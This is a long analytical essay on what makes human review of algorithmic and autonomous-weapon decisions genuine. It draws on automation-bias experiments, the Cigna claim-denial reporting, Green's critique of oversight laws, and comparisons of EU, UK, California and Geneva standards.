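Horowitz and Scharre reached their definition by another route, from the way armed forces already use weapons. They start with a case that any definition should exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. To rule this out, they propose three components of meaningful human control:

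- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful
- designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively

Some campaigners went further. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked for full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without such awareness at least since the invention of the catapult, whose stones could not be recalled after launch. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in control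 because the pilot understands the missile and the situation well enough to judge whether the shot is lawful.

The officer with 20 seconds does better than the person with the light bulb, but probably not well enough. The officer makes a conscious decision and knows its consequences. But the target's sex is not enough information to establish that an attack on him is lawful, so the lawfulness of the decision depends on what other people have already established. Horowitz and Scharre allow an operator to rely on colleagues' decisions, provided that this does not become blind trust. Their definition is weak here because it judges what is reasonable by existing practice, and so will tend to approve of that practice. An army and its critics would disagree about what counts as "enough information".

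Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studied how armed forces choose targets, takes the point about relying on others much further in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018). She describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm, a recommended choice of weapons, an aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or make a legal analysis at any stage, and in that weather will probably never see the compound.

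Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had examined the target before the aircraft took off, although anyone who looked only at the pilot would see something close to the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that human control in targeting is distributed among many people who make critical decisions at different times, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She would therefore ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over those decisions, rather than focus on the last click. On her account, a rule that concentrates on that click could be based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces work.

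This describes the F-16 mission well, but distributing control can also leave nobody in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who were not replying to Ekelhof, describe how this could happen. The programmers know exactly what a weapon cannot do, but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume the commanders will take it. The commanders accept responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and in this case nobody does both.

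Something similar could happen with a target list. The staff who tested the software might know that about a tenth of the names are wrong and expect the approving officers to catch them. The officers might assume that the staff have already checked the names. In that case, nobody would have checked whether a particular man on the list is a militant.

Whether a quick approval is justified therefore depends on the whole process. The F-16 pilot can reasonably press the switch because identifiable people have examined that compound. But if a family took shelter there after the planners had finished, the pilot would be the last person who could stop the attack and would have no way of knowing they were there. A test of distributed control would have to establish who made each judgement the law requires, what they knew, and who would notice if that judgement stopped being true.

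### Who takes the blame

A "moral crumple zone" is an operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish (2019) introduces the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* through accidents in which the people blamed had only limited control.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Shutting off the pumps made the accident worse, but the operators' inference was reasonable given what they could see. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described the deeper problems at the plant, but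 it too wrote that the incident would have been minor without human failures.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer stopped giving the stall warning, which came back whenever the pilots began to correct the mistake. Elish accepts that the crew should have been able to recover. But American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

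Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A sign-off can put a person in this position deliberately. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The car would have found the gap and judged the speeds of nearby vehicles, but the click would have made the lane change the driver's decision. Ben Green, a researcher quoted by Wilson and colleagues, similarly argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

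A sign-off can create blame without creating control. Whether it also creates legal liability depends on the law. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal rules. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal role, which a signature might supply. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so an officer who could not have known that a target was a civilian should be hard to convict, but could still lose their career.

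Whether the blame is fair depends on why the officer did not know. If the officer had surveillance footage of the target and did not bother to open it, they deserve much of the blame. If the commander allowed 20 seconds per target and supplied no footage, responsibility traces back to the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must make this check possible. An officer who realises in the first week that nobody could verify these targets, and says nothing, shares some of the responsibility, though less than the person who set the pace. An army that blames the officer for approving the wrong man should be able to name the fact the officer could have found and show that the officer was free to act on it.

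## What human reviewers do in practice

Researchers can test whether reviewers notice facts that should change a decision by planting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. Many recent experiments involve doctors, partly because researchers can use old cases where the correct diagnosis is known.

### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and that the group with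 flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course clearly didn't stop the errors from affecting the doctors' reasoning, but the trial can't show whether it helped, since everyone had taken it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that GPT-4 made on its own. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with almost no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with the list adopted its top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Those with almost no explanation adopted its diagnosis in 25 to 31 per cent of cases, and those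 with step-by-step reasoning did so in 30 per cent. Radiologists who saw the list therefore deferred to mistakes more often, even though a list seems the more careful format because comparing alternatives is normal medical practice.

The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points better than those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors spot the model's errors. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases, against 75 when it gave only a diagnosis and 65 for the top diagnosis when it gave a list). The radiologists' advantage held after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right, but not when the comparison was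 limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better advice rather than better checking.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from AI. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched sides of a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected their own error in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but a larger share of the assessments in which the AI was wrong.

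*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 46 per cent correctly, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

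Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot, but this doesn't show how many would have noticed a wrong assessment.

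### Cadets, risk scores and stereotypes

Researchers have studied military reviewers much less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

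In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when its testing was described as unfinished, but the public changed theirs about as often in both cases.

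Differences other than training could also explain the cadets' results. They were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot rule out every other difference. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though this figure appears to include people who already agreed with the AI.

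The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. People also make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A hiring manager who never opens the applications marked red is likely to make many of these.

A risk score can also change a decision even if the reviewer doesn't defer to it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A judge who rejects the software's recommendation might still, without noticing, give less weight to the defendant's job or family.

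Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for another pattern, which they call selective adherence, in which officials are more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022). In one, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. People did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert in any of the experiments.

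### Courts, welfare offices and Cigna

Outside the laboratory, researchers can often measure the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. They usually can't measure the detection rate, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong.

American judges often override risk scores. According to Green, they frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of these overrides may rest on facts that the score omits, and a court never learns what a detained person would have done if released. The racial disparity is harder to justify. A high override rate therefore shows that people are using their authority, but doesn't show that their decisions are good.

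Police in London had the opposite problem with live facial recognition, judging the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green also reports a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

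The best-documented example of token review comes from health insurance. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of them said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

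The process gave these doctors nothing to judge. They had not come to believe the machine's output, so this was not really automation bias. The former executive who developed the system said that reviewing each claim by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases each had cleared, and one director had rejected 121,000 in two months.

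One of the patients, himself a doctor, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal, so appeals could reveal only a few of the wrong denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The published figures also don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If the list was good, most may have been right. But if the figures are accurate, they do establish that the doctors' signatures had no effect on whether the denials were right.

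Cigna's internal records are unusually solid evidence of very fast sign-offs. The reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve each target are weaker. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think these reports were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

### When a human makes the result worse

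*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in a sign-off. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which is a small effect.

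When people performed better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI performed better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

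A reviewer can lower accuracy even while catching many errors. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 cases right. The reviewer catches five of the ten errors but also overturns eight of the 90 correct recommendations. That leaves 87 correct decisions, three fewer than the software would have made alone.

Newer evidence shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by October 2026. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone. People checked only a small sample of the agents' work. The experiments also differed too much for the average to predict how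 any particular workplace will perform.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors in the trial had a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

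Several of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. If newer models outperform reviewers on more tasks, the pooled results suggest that a human veto will more often lower average accuracy. Their remaining errors will also be rarer, and therefore harder for reviewers to catch.

### What changes a reviewer's performance

People check less when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect another. The mammogram results are therefore more worrying, since the radiologists missed many errors even though 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong.

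Workload also matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, when experts abandoned correct answers, their new estimates were further from the truth if they were under time pressure, though time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often. At Cigna, dashboards allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later investigation republished by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance. A former employee recalled medical directors protesting that they could not do the job well in that time.

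Giving reviewers time to check everything may not be enough. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline grades or areas where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops recorded how participants felt but did not measure whether selective checking caught more errors. Selective checking would also leave some students' grades without human review, which matters if the law requires a person to consider every case.

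Disagreeing with an AI often takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click, it also encourages reviewers to agree. Green lists this requirement among the practices that still need testing. Asking for a short reason whether reviewers agree or disagree would at least make the effort more equal.

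The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An organisation that measures only speed makes its staff accountable for speed instead, and the Cigna scorecards are an extreme case.

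Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's is one of the more promising remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures that have reduced over-reliance in experiments, and Green, who is pessimistic about most remedies, accepts that it can help. The cadets and the pathology experts both answered first, which may be one reason they gave up few correct answers, but the experiments differed too much in other ways for a direct comparison. The drawback is that a reviewer who forms an independent view of each case still does most of the work that the software was supposed to do.

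Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit in 2024, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task, which plausibly reconciles these results. For example, a reviewer can read the contract line that an explanation points to, whereas an explanation that attributes a low score to "employment history" mainly gives the reviewer a reason to agree.

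Training did not eliminate automation bias in the studies that Green reviews, and neither did explicit instructions to verify the software's output. Training also cannot preserve a skill that people no longer practise. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists' skills have already declined after they became used to AI assistance.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a human check all of it. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though they caution that this is only a correlation. For example, a bank could have software calculate whether an applicant can afford a loan, and have an employee find out whether a recent illness explains the applicant's missed payments.

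### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. He argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He therefore thinks the policies make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies escape blame.

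One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks a court that doesn't trust a score enough to let it affect anyone's sentence shouldn't show it to judges.

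Green would make agencies justify a system in writing before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, that it is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it. To show the last of these, they would test the proposed form of review in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve this justification, and the agency would have to keep monitoring its reviewers afterwards.

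Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. But practising doctors also followed wrong advice in the recent medical trials, which suggests that the problem is not limited to online workers. The rates of following wrong advice range from a few per cent to more than half, and they vary with things that an institution can change. This evidence supports Green's demand for testing more strongly than his pessimism about the results.

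The pooled results also use a higher standard than most oversight needs to meet. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from synergy, in which a human and an AI perform better together than either would alone. Suppose the reviewer who caught five errors and introduced eight was a doctor checking scans. If the five were missed tumours and the eight were unnecessary follow-up tests, most patients would gladly accept the lower accuracy. Averages that count every mistake equally therefore don't show whether a reviewer is worth having.

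Green supports his claim about legitimacy with cases rather than measurements. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a "second opinion" when critics objected. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. These cases show that officials use human review as a defence, but not that they would have rejected the systems without that defence. The officials might instead have automated the decisions completely, and in Michigan's benefit fraud cases the error rate was far higher when no human had reviewed the decision.

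Requiring proof in advance has limits, though it seems sensible. People may check more carefully in an experiment than in their daily work, and Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changes over time. A city council may also approve a long technical report without understanding it, which would repeat the rubber-stamping at a higher level. His proposal covers government agencies, so it would not have affected Cigna.

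Another reply is that people may be owed a review even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. The carer returning to work could reasonably want someone to consider the reason for the employment gap, even if the employer still rejected the application.

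Green accepts much of this. Under his scheme, decisions that need a lot of discretion would be left mainly or solely to humans, and agencies could add an algorithm only if research showed that it helped. He doubts that someone who starts from a score exercises such discretion, and the experiments on risk scores partly support him. Discretion can also be unfair, as when judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently. The argument from fairness therefore supports having a reviewer who hears the person, considers the circumstances and gives reasons that somebody else can challenge, but it doesn't justify a doctor denying a claim without opening the file.

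## The legal and military tests compared, condition by condition

The Cigna doctors were qualified and signed each denial before it took effect, but according to former employees, they never opened the files, so their signatures made no difference. A review can therefore meet several sensible conditions without being genuine. The legal and military tests contain seven such conditions between them, and the table shows how each test treats them.

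The EU column follows the regulators' guidelines and the court rulings, and the UK column follows the ICO's draft guidance. The Geneva column follows the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which is more detailed than the text that states adopted in September 2026. The last column follows the philosophical theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

| Condition | EU | UK | California | Geneva | Tracking and tracing |
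|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing before effect | Required; later review is a separate safeguard | Required, while the outcome can still change | Required, as part of making the decision | Required, but one assessment can cover many strikes | No set time; understanding can come long before |
| Authority | To change the decision | To change it, with discretion | To make or change it, based on the analysis | A responsible chain of command | Not listed; the process must respond to human reasons |
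| Information independent of the system | All the relevant data; source not specified | The data behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Not mentioned | Not listed; the process must respond to the relevant facts |
| Competence | Required in general terms | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Training in the weapon's capabilities and limits | At least one person able to understand the system and its effects |
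| Enough time | Not in the guidelines; the Dutch regulator asks about it | Not listed | Not listed | Timely deactivation, but no minimum for the assessment | Not listed |
| Actual consideration of the case | Required | Required for every decision | Required | Of the operation, not of each target | Not required of any one person |
| Answerability | The organisation must prove the involvement | The organisation should keep a record | Not in the definition | States and individuals remain responsible | At least one person whom others may fairly blame |

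None of the five tests sets a minimum time for the review, although the best-known reports of token review, from Cigna and Gaza, both describe reviews that lasted only seconds. Only California's test expressly requires the reviewer to consider information beyond the system's output.

### Agreeing, disagreeing and being punished for it

If a loan officer studies every file over a year and agrees with the software every time because it is always right, the officer meets all seven conditions without a single override. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a monitor who deliberately leaves a process alone but would have stopped a defective output.

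A bored colleague who rejects one recommendation in ten at random has authority, acts in time and changes outcomes, so the colleague's statistics look better than the careful officer's. But if the software is right in 95 per cent of cases, then on average 95 per cent of these reversals replace a correct decision with a wrong one. The colleague fails only because nobody considered the cases. Actual consideration is therefore a necessary condition, and meeting the other six can't make up for its absence.

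The staff manual gives another officer the right to override the software, but every override requires a written justification and a talk with a supervisor, and it reduces the officer's bonus. This officer will probably still step in when the software has confused two people with the same name, but doubtful cases will go through. Authority is therefore a matter of degree, and the consequences of using it determine which errors go uncorrected. The legal tests cover whether a reviewer is allowed to change the decision, but it would be more informative to find out what happened to the last few reviewers who did.

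If the officer accepts the smaller bonus and overrides the AI anyway, that decision is as human as any other. But the employer can't take credit for it, because an arrangement that works only when staff act against their own interests will fail with most staff.

### What the reviewer can find out

A reviewer needs independent information wherever the mistake could lie in the facts. Suppose a recruiter receives a half-page summary of each applicant, written by the same software that makes the recommendation. The recruiter has ten minutes per applicant, full authority and plenty of experience, and reads each summary closely. The recruiter will notice if a summary mentions ten years in the trade and then recommends rejection for inexperience, but has no way of knowing if it leaves out a qualification.

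Opening the CV is enough to give the recruiter "independent" evidence, even though the software used it too, because the applicant wrote it and the software has not selected from it. The condition matters less when the facts are beyond dispute and the only question is what to do about them, as when a manager decides whether three late arrivals deserve a warning. Even then, the employee may have an explanation that the clocking-in system didn't record.

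Sometimes nobody can examine the evidence without a machine. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon whose display overlays the AI's classification of tissue on the patient's body, a judgement the surgeon could not form by other means. They also describe a hospital doctor who learned to recognise which patients are in danger partly through long use of a warning system. The doctor can overrule the system but may share its blind spots. In such cases, an independent check has to come from another instrument or from colleagues who tested the system against known results.

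Competence covers knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system, and a reviewer can partly make up for a lack of one with the other. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's answer can catch errors without knowing how the software works. A commander who will never see the targets depends almost entirely on knowing how the weapon behaves. The commander's nearest equivalent to a case file is the target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. People need to know more about the system when they see less of the case, so the ICO's demand for training in a system's logic is stricter than necessary for someone who works through the whole file but essential for someone who mostly sees scores.

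A clerk who spends ten hours reading 200 files, at three minutes each, and then approves them all with one click has considered 200 cases. A clerk who approves them one at a time in 200 seconds almost certainly hasn't. The single click is still suspicious because it lets a person skip the reading, and because one doubtful file may hold up 199 good ones, which gives the clerk a reason to let it through.

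Enough time deserves its own line in the table, even though considering a case already requires it, because the employer sets the workload while only the reviewer controls their own attention. An employer who allows ten seconds for a 20-page file does not meet the time requirement, and nobody has to prove what the reviewer was thinking. A fixed minimum for all work would make little sense, since comparing two account numbers takes a few seconds and judging a fraud accusation may take a day.

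Whether a review is genuine depends on the other six conditions, not on answerability. An anonymous reviewer who meets all six has still exercised judgement. Answerability helps outsiders find out whether a review was genuine, and people who must answer for their accuracy tend to check more carefully. Holding a reviewer answerable is fair only when the other conditions hold. If a summary leaves out a qualification, the person who decided that recruiters would see only summaries should answer for it.

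### Judging each case or setting limits in advance

The legal and military tests differ most on whether a person must look at individual cases, and the military setting alone does not explain the difference. A commander who sends drones into a valley for one hour and allows them to attack only artillery may have done everything the Geneva texts ask, even without seeing any of the targets. Someone who ran a hiring process this way, setting the terms but looking at no applicants, would have no meaningful involvement under the ICO's criteria.

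The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the fact that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could judge this for a week-long search of a city. Limits on target type, area and time reduce the possible outcomes to a number that a person can think through. On this account, a commander who sets these limits but does not make the judgement has not met the requirement.

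The argument works only for targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but may be a civilian object again by the time the weapon finds it. People's status changes fastest, because a fighter can be wounded or surrender within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. It finds that most current systems already operate where there are no civilians, and that a human supervises almost all of them in real time.

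Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, thinks even this puts the judgement at the wrong moment. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one the attacker is about to hit. Before launch, a commander can decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that doesn't settle whether the object on the sensor is a launcher. If the weapon chooses its own targets, only the weapon can perform the last task, and it does so after the commander has finished judging.

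One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Humans have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match must be, and the weapon does the rest. Sari concludes that if humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. The ICRC does not accept that consequence, since it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons.

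The ICRC's best answer is its distinction between technical tasks, which a machine may perform, and the judgement that an attack is lawful. If the area contains only sea and enemy ships, little legal judgement remains once a radar signal has been matched to a library. Sari replies that the duty to verify cannot be divided so neatly. His objection is stronger when the match is less direct. The SPICE-250, another weapon he describes, compares sensor data with learned characteristics of target types, so it uses visual features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts.

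Both positions require a weapon that behaves as the commander expects. Limits set in advance are only as good as the predictions they are based on, and the September text is less specific than the drafts about what would support such predictions. Human Rights Watch reports that it omits the drafts' references to predictability, reliability and traceability, as well as explainability. According to the chair's summary for the United Nations review conference, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

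Setting limits in advance is therefore justified when the cases are alike in the respects that matter and stay that way, and when waiting for a human would defeat the purpose. Data protection law usually deals with the opposite situation, in which applicants differ in ways that nobody lists beforehand, such as eight years spent caring for a parent. The file is available, no enemy is jamming the connection, and a day's delay does little harm. Unlike a radar station, the applicant also has a claim to consideration.

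Data protection already gives limits a small role, as in the ICO's example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. The same reasoning could cover an employer who requires van drivers to have a driving licence and lets software reject applicants without one, but it does not cover a decision based on a score.

Limits can still protect applicants alongside individual review, or where the law permits solely automated decisions. An employer could forbid its software from rejecting anyone because of a career gap, cap daily rejections, and halt the process if the share of rejected applicants suddenly rises. Baum and Laux call this control anticipatory. They count it as involvement in a running system, rather than as part of the design, only if people can inspect the results and revise the limits.

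Individual judgement also applies to weapons wherever there is time for it, as there may be with a list of named people. Sari names three ways to deal with legal questions that arise after launch: the weapon can hand control back to a human, resolve the question itself, or break off the attack. He considers handing back control self-defeating because it slows the attack. His objection is convincing for missile defence, but much less so for a drone that can circle above a parked vehicle for twenty minutes while an officer looks at the image.

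Breaking off would also suit civilian software. A lender could let its system decide only the applications that fall clearly within rules people have tested, and send the rest to an employee who has time to read them. The law would still treat the system's decisions as solely automated, but the employee would no longer have to pretend to review everything.

### How adding a human removes a system from the rules

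Data protection law and the Geneva definition differ over what a human should judge, but they share a loophole. Both define what they regulate partly by the absence of a human, so adding a human can take a loan decision or an air strike outside the rules. The ICRC's position paper likewise excludes software that only supports human decisions.

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a death, while one by decision-support software does harm only if humans act on it, so the human is an extra barrier. SIPRI adds that the distinction can blur in practice, and it disappears if the humans always act on what the software proposes.

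The exemption then rewards organisations that review carelessly. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 applications a month. One spends 15 minutes genuinely reviewing each refusal, which takes 250 hours. The other has someone click to approve each refusal in two seconds, which takes about 33 minutes. If the regulator checks only whether a person approved each refusal, both lenders get the same exemption. Competition would push lenders towards the two-second approval even if none of them set out to evade the law.

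EU guidelines, UK law and California's definition all test the quality of the human involvement, however imperfectly, but the Geneva definition does not. Israel told the United Nations meeting that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". That is true of staff who have investigated the target, but it overstates the judgment made by an officer who accepted a name from a list after 20 seconds.

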